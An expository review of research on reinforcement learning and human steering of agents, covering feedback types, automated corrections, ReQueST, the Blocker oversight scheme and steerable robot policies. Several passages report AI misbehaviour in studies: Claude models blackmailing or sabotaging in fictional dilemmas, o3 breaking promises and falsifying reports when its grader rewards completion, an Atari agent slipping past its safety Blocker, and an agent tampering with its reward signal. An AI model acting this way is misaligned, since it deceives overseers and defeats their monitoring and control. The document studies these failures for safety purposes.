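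According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, other recent industry reports found that most safety-relevant behaviour was already in place before reinforcement learning. Beam's own results, which include 318 training runs, partly support this. The model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning predicted its later behaviour, but reinforcement learning could greatly change how common a behaviour was. Predictions were more accurate when they also accounted for how much reward each behaviour earned.

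In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested directly whether early training lasts. They worked with older Claude models that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training one model on examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

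Kutasov and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on the constitution. Those three kept their advantage, and alignment improved further during the run. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour (in Beam's terms, g was positive), so the experiment shows that the effects of early training can last when the reward supports them. A reward that is unrelated to the behaviour, or that favours the opposite, is a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit its reward in environments that encourage this. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, about AI agents that design alignment training, also leaves open whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

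The early training may also affect behaviour in fewer situations than it appears to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Poor generalisation is a separate problem from losing a behaviour during further training, but it matters here because reinforcement learning puts a model in many situations that its examples never covered, where the behaviour may be absent from the start.

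Reward can also change what a behaviour depends on. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and the task then turns out to be impossible without it. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy was taught that its grader, the program that scores its answers, rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy was taught the reverse.

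An early version broke its promise in 40 per cent of runs if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and in 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late version broke it in 87 and 9 per cent of runs respectively. Someone who tested only the copies that expected a reward for honesty would conclude that the model had become more honest during training. The experiment shows that good behaviour after reinforcement learning can depend heavily on what the model has learned that its grader rewards. It does not measure how well taught honesty holds up, because these versions had no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a test where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

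A possible cause is that trying to satisfy the grader earns reward in every environment, whereas a specific habit, such as checking a particular kind of file, earns it in only a few. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a toy model, where sufficiently varied training makes reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common, and likewise predicts that varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Such measurements could show, before a taught habit disappears, whether the reward is weakening it.

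Grader-following does not always rise during reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, which would fit the toy model, or the effect may depend on something particular to OpenAI's run.

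## What does steering cost, and which kind of input is worth it?

If reinforcement learning can erase a taught habit, someone may have to teach it more than once, so it matters how much time and skill teaching takes. A person can demonstrate only what she can do herself, but feedback can be useful even from someone who can't do the task well. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the example of a coach who improves a professional athlete's game by commenting on it, though the coach could never play as well. They also describe a trade-off between how much information an input gives the agent and how much effort it takes to provide. An input that takes a second may still require a lot of time overall if the agent needs thousands of them.

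### Approval, the cheapest input

The input that takes the least effort from a teacher is pressing one button for good and another for bad. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method from 2009, needs only this input. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes each signal as −1, 0 or +1. The agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to these signals and then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

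According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the original TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent considers only immediate approval. This can prevent loops. Suppose an owner gives a delivery robot +1 for every step towards a goal ten steps away, and says nothing when it steps back. With γ at 0.99, stepping forwards and back for ever would earn more than reaching the goal, as it did with the waypoint bonus. A TAMER agent compares only the +1 for stepping forwards with the 0 for stepping back, so it keeps moving towards the goal. It can ignore later rewards because, as *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) points out, a person already considers long-term effects when she judges an action.

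*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network that could learn from video-game images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving about 1,000 signals. Because people react late, the method applies each signal to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, or roughly 76 frames. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, while agents trained with the original TAMER learned nothing useful. The trainers had played only two recorded games themselves, so their scores were easy to beat, but the average agent also outscored a professional game tester. Bowling was the only game tested, and it suits this kind of feedback because trainers can soon see from the falling pins whether a throw was good.

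TAMER assumes that a person always gives the same action the same grade. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, found that people's feedback depends on how the agent currently behaves. Suppose a clumsy grasp leads to success half the time. While the robot succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts overall, its owner praises the grasp. Once the robot succeeds in 80 per cent, she scolds it for the same grasp. TAMER would average the two signals and treat her as indifferent. Her feedback is closer to the advantage,

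A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the average value of the state under the current policy. The grasp's advantage was 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 at first and is now 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), praise makes an action more likely than it is under the current policy, and scolding makes it less likely, so a designer should not treat this feedback as a fixed reward. Bahrpeyma extends the point to any training signal that depends on the learner's current ability. A signal that means "better than usual" also fades as the agent improves, because less of what it does is better than usual. Teachers may tire too. Wang found that complex tasks can be hard to learn from such feedback alone, and added natural language so that people could break a task into parts.

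### Six inputs compared

The figures below come from individual experiments, mostly on small tasks, so they give rough sizes rather than general rates.

| Input | Human time | Skill needed | Information per input | Who or what limits quality | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | An hour for a small gridworld; 44 to 50 revisions for Lunar Lander | Programming, and a grasp of how rewards add up | A score for every situation | The designer's foresight | The best policy under the reward does not do the task |
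| Primitives | About an hour for four in Lunar Lander | Seeing which behaviours recur | A whole behaviour, reusable later | Whoever chose the set, unless basic actions remain available | Missing or useless primitives |
| Demonstrations | 20 to 30 per task for HIL-SERL | Being able to do the task | An action for every step | The demonstrator, if the agent only copies | Errors in states that nobody demonstrated |
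| Corrections | A fifth of training steps in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study | Controlling the robot and noticing trouble | An action for each corrected step, in states the robot reaches | The operator, if the agent only copies; otherwise mainly the reward | Corrections worse than the robot's own action |
| Preference comparisons | 3 to 5 seconds each; 700 for a simulated robotics task | Recognising the better behaviour | At most 1 bit | The judge, and the range of clips she sees | All the clips look equally bad |
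| Approval signals | About 1,000 in 15 minutes | Recognising good behaviour | At most 1.6 bits, spread over several seconds | The judge | A standard that shifts as the agent improves |

In 15 minutes, a person can give three to six times as many approval signals as comparisons. However, many of those signals are redundant, and the agent has to infer which moment each one refers to. In a comparison, the person sees both clips together, so their standard has little time to shift.

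### Equal labels, unequal effort

Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, most involving walking robots or driving. Four kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which score a group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. For each kind, they used programs to generate up to 10,000 labels from the true reward or from expert agents, with no people involved. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an agent.

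Descriptions, either scored or compared, generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Descriptions were also the least affected by noise, while rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. With fewer labels, comparisons still did relatively well, but ratings and descriptions did worse. Part of the drop for descriptions may come from the test itself, because Metz and colleagues discarded descriptions at random instead of regrouping the situations.

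Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections matched the true reward least, but how closely a reward matched the true one hardly predicted how well the agent performed. A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with a demonstration-based reward that correlated poorly with the true one. Averaging the rewards from all six kinds of feedback worked as well as the best single kind for one running robot, but no better than the single kinds did on average for a walking one.

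These results do not show which input makes the best use of a person's time, because Metz and colleagues equalised the number of labels, not the effort of giving them. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take about 11 hours, but nobody could easily supply 10,000 of the descriptions used in the study, since each was the average true reward of a cluster of situations. Metz and colleagues also kept only corrections that improved on the original behaviour. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, up to 48 per cent of a participant's corrections were no better than what the robot was about to do, so corrections from real people could do worse than those Metz and colleagues tested.

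### What people report

Merker and colleagues measured effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire normally scored from 0 to 100. Twelve people who compared paths for a robot carrying coffee rated the physical demand at 3.8. In an earlier study by the same group, twelve other people who gave a robot hands-on demonstrations to fill gaps in its training rated the physical demand at 31.7.

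The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant. The overall score averages six items, and the physical item accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Without it, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons were thus less physically demanding, but there is little sign that they were mentally easier. The groups came from separate studies, so other differences between the studies may also have affected the ratings. Within the newer study, telling people which feature to watch significantly reduced their workload, while giving the robot a better starting estimate of the reward made no difference.

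Comparing groups of clips can get more feedback from each minute of a person's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that sorts clips by similarity and shows the groups in a circular chart. The user picks two groups and says which is better. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the system draws eight of the 40 possible pairs, because policies trained on every pair often got stuck.

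Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to train a simulated hopping robot, for 21 minutes each. With the group interface, they gave 86.7 per cent more preferences and made slightly fewer mistakes (10.8 per cent against 12.8). The average final reward was 1,043 with the group interface and 648 with the pairwise one, but with only ten people the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more efficient but harder to use, and several commented on the mental effort.

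Kompatscher and colleagues also report a 69 per cent gain in final reward, using simulated users on six tasks. These users chose groups by their true average reward, which a real person can only estimate by watching. When both methods had the same number of preferences, the gain shrank and was no longer significant. In that comparison, groups picked by an algorithm did worse than single pairs, so much of the benefit seems to depend on a user who chooses well.

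### Letting a program make the corrections

Corrections need the most continuous attention, which makes them an obvious target for automation. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to watch a robot while it practises with HIL-SERL, and to take over when progress stalls, as people tend to do. The model estimates the value V of the robot's situation, which rises towards 1 at success, and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

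Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) · Σ γᵣⁱ(ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ)

ΔV is the change in value over one step, and γᵣ gives older steps less weight. Ignoring γᵣ, five steps without progress at ε = 0.02 give a risk of 0.07 when V is 0.3, but only 0.01 when V is 0.9. The model therefore allows more steps without progress near the end of a task. When the risk is too high, it searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and steers the arm towards a good state that the robot reached afterwards.

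On five real tasks, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent, and success rose from 81 to 88 per cent. With 20 trials per task, the rise is seven more successes in 100 trials, which could be chance. The figure for human control also leaves out the earlier interventions that went into the memory.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, replaces the fixed trigger with a scheduler that learns during training. The scheduler can let the robot's policy act, pull the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program built from primitives for moving and gripping. It must sometimes let the policy act alone to measure how good the policy has become. People controlled 0.77 per cent of steps, compared with 54.03 per cent for HIL-SERL. The success rate was 89.67 per cent, against HIL-SERL's 83.67 per cent. In these tests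 the original UniIntervene again cut human control by more than half, but its success rate only equalled HIL-SERL's.

People or programs still steered the robot for an average of 56 per cent of training steps, and programs did nearly all of this. On a ring-moving task, the policy's own share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rose from zero to 88 per cent. When Lin and colleagues removed the program built from primitives, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Without the pull towards the demonstrated path, it was about 50 per cent. Much of the human knowledge was now built into the primitives rather than supplied by the operator, and the 0.77 per cent does not include the work of designing them.

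In an hour of training, hands-on control would fall from about 32 minutes to 28 seconds, but that doesn't include time spent watching. Someone still has to be ready to take over in an emergency, so unless she can watch several robots at once, the job still takes her an hour.

Automating corrections also changes what the robot can learn from them. When an owner pushes the arm away from her laptop, she may be telling the robot something that the success reward leaves out. UniIntervene's model learned its values from successful and failed runs, and it reacts only to a lack of progress. If the robot carries a cup quickly over the laptop, the estimated risk stays low and the model doesn't intervene. Nothing would have triggered it to redirect the arm in Mo and colleagues' bell-pressing task either.

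Lin and colleagues put automated corrections in the same store as demonstrations and human corrections. An agent that tried to infer its owner's wishes from that store would learn mostly from a program's behavior. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may act too early or too late if its value estimates are poor, and that its memory may not cover new kinds of failure. People are still needed for rare or unsafe situations, so operators mostly handle the hard cases.

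### When does an hour of primitives pay off?

Suppose someone can either spend an hour defining reusable primitives or teach each task separately with 15 minutes of comparisons, as in the Lunar Lander experiment. If a task takes c minutes of human time without primitives and d minutes with them, the hour pays for itself after

n = 60/(c − d)

tasks. This ignores computing time and assumes that every task can use the same primitives.

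| Minutes per task without primitives (c) | Minutes per task with primitives (d) | Tasks until the hour pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 6 |
| 15 | 10 | 12 |
| 15 | 15 | Never |
| 45 | 15 | 2 |

If comparisons always work, four tasks is the best case, because it assumes that later tasks take no time once the primitives exist. In Lunar Lander, demonstrating with the primitives took about 15 minutes, the same as comparisons, so on time alone the hour would never be recovered. The last row allows for failures. Comparisons alone worked in one of three runs, and at that rate a person who starts again after each failure needs 45 minutes per success. If primitives always work, the hour is then recovered after two tasks. If comparisons actually work two times in three, which is possible given only three runs, c is 22.5 minutes and recovering the hour takes eight tasks.

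Primitives are more useful for harder behaviours, provided that the tasks have enough in common. Kompatscher and colleagues needed 34 to 40 minutes of group comparisons for each of three new behaviours, including the splits and a double backflip. If primitives cut 35 minutes to 15, the time saved would equal the hour spent on primitives after three tasks. But each behaviour was for a robot with a different body, and primitives for one would probably not have worked on another. If only half of a person's tasks can use her primitives, every number in the last column doubles.

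### Choosing an input

A written reward is the sensible choice if a simple test captures success and the agent succeeds often enough by chance to learn from it. If the agent almost never succeeds, it makes sense to add demonstrations, as long as somebody can do the task. Corrections are worth the extra attention when the robot keeps getting into trouble that the demonstrations didn't cover. They are safest alongside a success reward, which lets the agent learn to do the task better than a clumsy operator.

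Primitives make sense for a family of tasks with common parts, or for a machine that people cannot control well enough to demonstrate anything.

People can judge behaviour they see even when nobody can write a test for it or demonstrate it. Comparisons suit behaviour whose quality shows on video, and they need an agent that already does a variety of things. When the important difference is invisible, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, a force sensor and a written penalty would work better. Approval suits short tasks with quick, visible results, especially when practice is scarce. Warnell and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues' method needed about 10 million steps of simulated practice, whereas Deep TAMER learned from 15 minutes of live play.

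The owner can reasonably let a program take over the corrections if the success test already covers everything she cares about. Otherwise, she should keep making at least some of them herself.

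## Does steering help people oversee a learned agent?

An owner who makes some of the corrections herself is also supervising the robot. To supervise it well, she must know what it is about to do, stop or redirect it in time, check afterwards what it did, and change how it behaves in future. A steering method can give her one of these abilities without the others. For example, she might use a keyboard to redirect an arm as it moves, but if nobody trains the robot on the redirected runs, it will make the same mistake the next day.

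### Knowing what the agent is about to do

Named primitives should make an agent easier to predict. If a screen shows "grasp the cup" followed by "shelve the cup", the owner learns more than she would from a list of twenty joint movements. How much more she learns depends on how closely the agent's behaviour matches the names.

The match between a command and the agent's behaviour can be loose even when the policy works well. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to follow short commands such as "move left". When its gripper was empty, the arm typically moved left and down, towards something it could pick up. When it was already holding an object, it might move left and up, towards a container. The recordings it learned from mostly show arms moving left to do something, so the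 policy learned the purpose along with the direction. This often helps, because the person doesn't have to spell out every detail. But if a carrot and a cube both lie to the right, "move right" can send the arm to either.

Names can also go out of date. The Lunar Lander demonstrations produced a new policy, so the user could no longer predict what it would do next from the names of her primitives, such as "drop".

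A preview shows the movement itself, so it doesn't depend on a name. The Lunar Lander interface used previews for teaching, and *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot system that uses them during the task. An AI model requests a movement, the control software plans it as a path, and the robot moves only along paths that the model could inspect first. In free space the arm follows the plan closely, so if it departs from the plan, it has almost always touched something. The model, rather than a person, can inspect the paths, and the simulation pauses during the inspection, whereas a real kitchen would keep changing.

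A planned path also leaves out most of the consequences of following it. The world model in *DREAMSTEER* (2026) predicts some of them. In one example, the robot presses a light switch and the light in the predicted images changes. Such examples show what the model can predict, but not how often it is right.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

People can also use predicted behaviour to teach the agent. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. The system first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour. It then generates imaginary runs, the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a neural network learns to predict those labels. Each label has a fixed reward. The agent starts work only once the user is satisfied with the reward model.

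The system composes its imaginary runs in four ways. It looks for:

- runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree most
- runs with the highest predicted reward, some of which the user may not like at all
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe states
- runs that differ most from those she has already labelled

Suppose the reward model for a delivery robot overrates the waypoint. A search for the highest predicted reward would find a run in which the robot circles the waypoint. The user could then mark the circling as neutral before a real robot did it.

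The runs also have to be believable. The search therefore maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) is the quantity of interest, such as the predicted reward of run τ, and p(τ) is the probability of the run under the environment model. For example, circling the waypoint might have a predicted reward of 6 and a log-probability of −10, while hovering in the air above it has a predicted reward of 8 and a log-probability of −50. With λ = 0 the search picks the hovering, and the user wastes her time judging something a wheeled robot cannot do. With any λ above 2/40 = 0.05, it picks the circling. If λ is too high, it returns only ordinary runs that teach the reward model little.

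In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The methods Reddy and colleagues compared it with did not learn to recognise any, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. However, all the labels came from simulated users, which do not tire or misread clips.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test using paid contractors and a three-dimensional arena, which the agent saw in the first person. The agent had to eat up to three apples by walking up to them. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

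Twenty contractors first explored the arena for a total of 160 hours while trying not to fall off, and their recordings trained the environment model. Contractors then spent ten hours rating 700 imaginary clips by drawing a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. To act, the agent imagined 128 random sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one and then planned again.

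The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than that of a standard reinforcement learning agent. The standard agent ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The only falls during training with ReQueST were contractors' mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues discarded the recordings with falls and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe, so the agent could learn to avoid the edge without anyone falling off it.

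The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the agent would have earned the most reward by standing next to one forever, much like circling the waypoint. The researchers therefore supplemented the contractors' judgements with a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward fell sharply, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

The method also works best when people can see danger coming. If an agent approaches a cliff edge gradually, people can mark the last few steps as bad. But a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes directly from safe to unsafe when it opens its gripper.

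### Stopping it in time

Even without a good model of the environment, a person can watch the real agent and block dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on three Atari games, with two of them as supervisors. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the supervisor replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the supervisor's decisions, took over permanently.

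In Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, the agent mastered the game without causing one. In Space Invaders, it learned to play without shooting its own barriers. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more reward by getting past the Blocker. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and dying at the right moment lets an agent replay an easy level and score more points. The first Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote to kill it, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. The final rate was 0.0001 deaths per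 frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision.

The amount of human labour depends on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ rose to around 100,000. If supervision had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. A safer agent thus makes the Blocker more expensive to train. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate is at least a year.

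One objection is that people react too late. Suppose a person needs 0.8 seconds to recognise a danger and a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second, the car stops within 1.9 metres of where the danger appeared. At 20 metres per second, it needs 41 metres. Abel and colleagues also discuss fast cars and conclude that a supervisor must sometimes recognise danger well before the accident. Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by slowing the games down and choosing catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. The trained Blocker reacts at machine speed, so human delay matters mainly while a person is collecting examples. If that person always intervenes late, though, the Blocker will learn to intervene late too.

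Abel and colleagues describe this kind of supervision in general terms. A "protocol program" sits between the agent and the environment, where it can change the agent's actions and the states and rewards it receives. The supervisor doesn't need to know how the agent works, so the same protocol can protect different agents. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues found that their Blocker also stopped an agent they had trained to seek catastrophes.

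The supervisor's knowledge can be rough. Suppose her estimate of each action's value is off by at most β, and she blocks every action that she rates more than 2β below her top choice. She never blocks the best action, because underrating it by β and overrating another by β can put it at most 2β below her top choice. Any action she allows is at most 4β worse than the best one. In the grid where a lava pit carries a penalty of 200 and the best action is worth at least 0, she will block every step into lava as long as her estimates are off by less than 50. The 4β limit applies to each action separately, so the losses from a series of permitted mistakes can add up.

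Abel and colleagues tested their scheme with a program as the supervisor. In a simple game where moving the paddle too fast brought a large penalty, an unprotected agent did almost as well as a protected one by the end of training, but its total return over all of training was about five times worse.

### Redirecting a trained policy

Blocking only prevents actions. To get a robot to do something else, a person needs commands that it follows, and ordinary vision-language-action models understand few of them. Chen and colleagues started with a collection of robot recordings that had about 38,000 task labels, such as "put the carrot in the pot". AI models located the objects and the gripper in each recording, divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and described each subtask in several ways. This produced nearly 2 million commands in six styles:

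| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "Put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" |
| Motion | "Move left" |
| Trace | Move the gripper along these points in the image |
| Point | Grasp the object at this point in the image |
| Combination | Move left from this point to the carrot at that point |

The policy then learned by imitation, without a reward, using these commands in place of the original labels. The recordings already contained movements to the left, but until then people had no way to ask for one.

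A human operator who could use all six styles completed nearly every task on a real robot arm. She had to wait at least two seconds between commands so that she couldn't drive the arm by hand. Every style worked better than giving the whole task as one instruction, but the best style depended on the situation. Points and traces helped most with objects whose names the policy had not learned. Motions worked best when the task involved left and right, and were also the best choice for an operator limited to one style.

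The operator's results show what someone who understands the scene and the robot can achieve. When a trained AI model chose the commands instead, success averaged 84.6 per cent, against 50.5 per cent for a standard policy trained on the same recordings. In a separate test on longer tasks, an off-the-shelf model completed 84 per cent of the steps on average when it could choose among command styles, and 64 per cent when it could use only subtasks. In one case, the robot kept confusing a hammer with a vegetable. A model limited to subtasks could detect the error but only repeat "reach for the hammer", whereas a model with more styles could command the arm to move up and to the right.

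Other methods redirect a policy without any retraining. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, a key press becomes the first few symbols of the robot's next movement, and the policy fills in the rest. Those first symbols describe the overall shape of the movement, and later ones add detail. How many to fix is a compromise between obeying the person and letting the policy do what it does well. The researchers placed four blocks around a bowl, told the robot to pick up "the block", and steered it towards one of them:

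| Symbols set by the user | Robot took the intended block | Straight-line distance ÷ distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

With one symbol, steering is too weak to select the block reliably. With six, the arm travels almost 1.8 times the direct distance and tends to overshoot, and obedience begins to fall. Two symbols were enough for this task, but users of the same system needed four for household tasks, so no single setting suits every task.

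When seven people used the system to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it, the success rate was 72.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the robot alone. In another task, they had to swap two sponges using a spare plate. The policy has no memory of earlier steps, so it never completed the swap alone and averaged 16.7 per cent of the required moves. When people kept track of the sponges, the average rose to 93.8 per cent. The researchers think that the policy also helped its users, for example by closing the drawer more gently than direct keyboard control would have done. They did not test direct control, so the study does not show how much better people did with the policy than they would have done without it.

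Some newer methods make the same compromise without a person. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write a score for the robot's movement, then pushes the movement towards a higher score while the policy generates it. One setting determines the strength of the push. *VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best strength at every step and leaves the policy's movement unchanged if no push would improve the score. This prevents useless pushes only to the extent that the score is accurate. In both systems, the owner has no further control after giving the initial instruction.

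### When the right behaviour exists but people cannot reach it

A policy may be able to do exactly what its user wants and still be hard to steer toward doing it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) divides the user's loss into two parts. The producibility gap is the difference between the best imaginable result and the best the model can produce. The steerability gap is the difference between the best the model can produce and what the user gets.

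Suppose a perfectly tidy kitchen is worth 10 to an owner. Her robot can achieve 9, but she only gets 5 from it, so the gaps are 1 and 4. A simpler robot with two buttons can achieve at most 6, but she gets 6 every time, so the gaps are 4 and 0. She is better off with the simpler robot. This argument for a small set of primitives doesn't depend on how fast an agent learns.

To isolate the steerability gap, Vafa and colleagues showed people a picture that an image generator had made and gave them five attempts to reproduce it with the same generator, so the model was always able to produce the target. Across ten generators and 554 targets, other people rated 60 per cent of the reproductions as unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if people made no progress.

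Besides bad descriptions, another cause was that the generator often did not produce what users had described. In 62 per cent of cases, judges thought the user's final description fitted the target better than it fitted the picture the generator had produced from it.

Choosing between images worked better than describing the one wanted. The researchers built a version in which the user started with a description and then picked repeatedly from suggested images, and the improvement was more than twice that from rewriting the text. The Lunar Lander user did something similar when she picked the best of several short rollouts. Images are static and can be discarded without consequence, so the result may not fully apply to a robot, but it suggests that people steer more accurately when they can see their options.

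### Checking what it did

*AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) examines control from the user's side. A user should be able to confirm that the system has understood her goal, influence how it pursues it, and verify the result. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that people and AI systems often work in such different ways that showing the user the real process would not help. They propose a "surrogate process", a simplified version of the real one that the user can read and change. For example, a program that writes code can first show its plan in plain steps, and the user can edit those steps instead of the code.

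A list of primitives can serve as a surrogate for a robot's movements. But the surrogate is separate from the real process, so the two can differ, as they did when "move left" meant "go and pick something up". The user then has to check the result as well as the plan.

The most serious objection to relying on human checks is that people can't judge what they can't see. In BIRD, for instance, raters could hardly tell from video how hard a robot was pressing on a patient's arm. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) offers a way to locate such failures. It describes an interface that selects some of the agent's behaviour, converts it into a form people can understand, and displays it. The person then explores the display and gives feedback. In the BIRD example, the conversion failed, and a force reading next to the video would help. In the Lunar Lander baseline,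 the selection failed because every clip showed a hovering craft, and no display could have made those clips informative.

An interface called DxHF applies the same idea to text. A language model breaks two long answers into individual claims and links corresponding claims so the reader can compare the answers point by point. Shi presents it as a way to improve feedback quality. DxHF is one of the paper's two case studies, and Shi helped design both interfaces, so the scheme is better supported as a checklist for designers than as a tested theory. With a display like this, the reader also has to check the extracted claims against the original answers, because the model can leave out the claim that matters.

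Some dangers will not be visible on any display. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise unsafe states. They consider this reasonable for current tasks, but perhaps not for future systems that interfere with their own training in ways people cannot recognise. They suggest that AI systems will have to help people make these judgements, an approach known as scalable oversight.

### Changing what it learns

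Noticing a mistake helps little if the owner can't prevent the next one. Feedback on imaginary clips changes the reward model, which changes the agent's behaviour in many situations at once. This gives the owner more influence than redirecting a single movement, but she also has to check the agent again, because a correction near the cliff could affect how it behaves near the gate.

An agent can also interfere with the signal that is supposed to change it. In another version of the apple arena, the distance between two movable blocks determined a standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward at the maximum whatever it did with the apples. The ReQueST agent's reward model came from judgements made in advance, so moving the blocks could not change it. That agent had already learned from people's curves that touching the blocks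 was bad, and it was the only one that could do the task, though it still touched them sometimes, especially in the smallest arena.

ReQueST also helps when people can't demonstrate a task. The contractors in the apple arena only had to explore without falling, and the agent worked out its own route to the apples. But few people can explore safely with a helicopter, and Rahtz and colleagues expect that aerobatics would still require expert demonstrations, because ordinary flying never reaches the states that aerobatics involves.

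### Can control make people trust an agent too much?

An owner may stop watching her robot because she can halt it at any time, or because it has a clean record. In Pong, the supervised agent never caused a catastrophe, but even after mastering the game it attempted one about once in every hundred episodes. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3, because continued training made it forget what it had learned from the penalties. Anyone who saw only the clean record might have switched the Blocker off. Agents that received the penalties without being blocked continued to cause catastrophes throughout training.

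The remedy is to record the actions the Blocker blocks and show that record to the owner. Saunders and colleagues counted these attempts, and the owner can learn far more about the agent from the count than from the absence of accidents.

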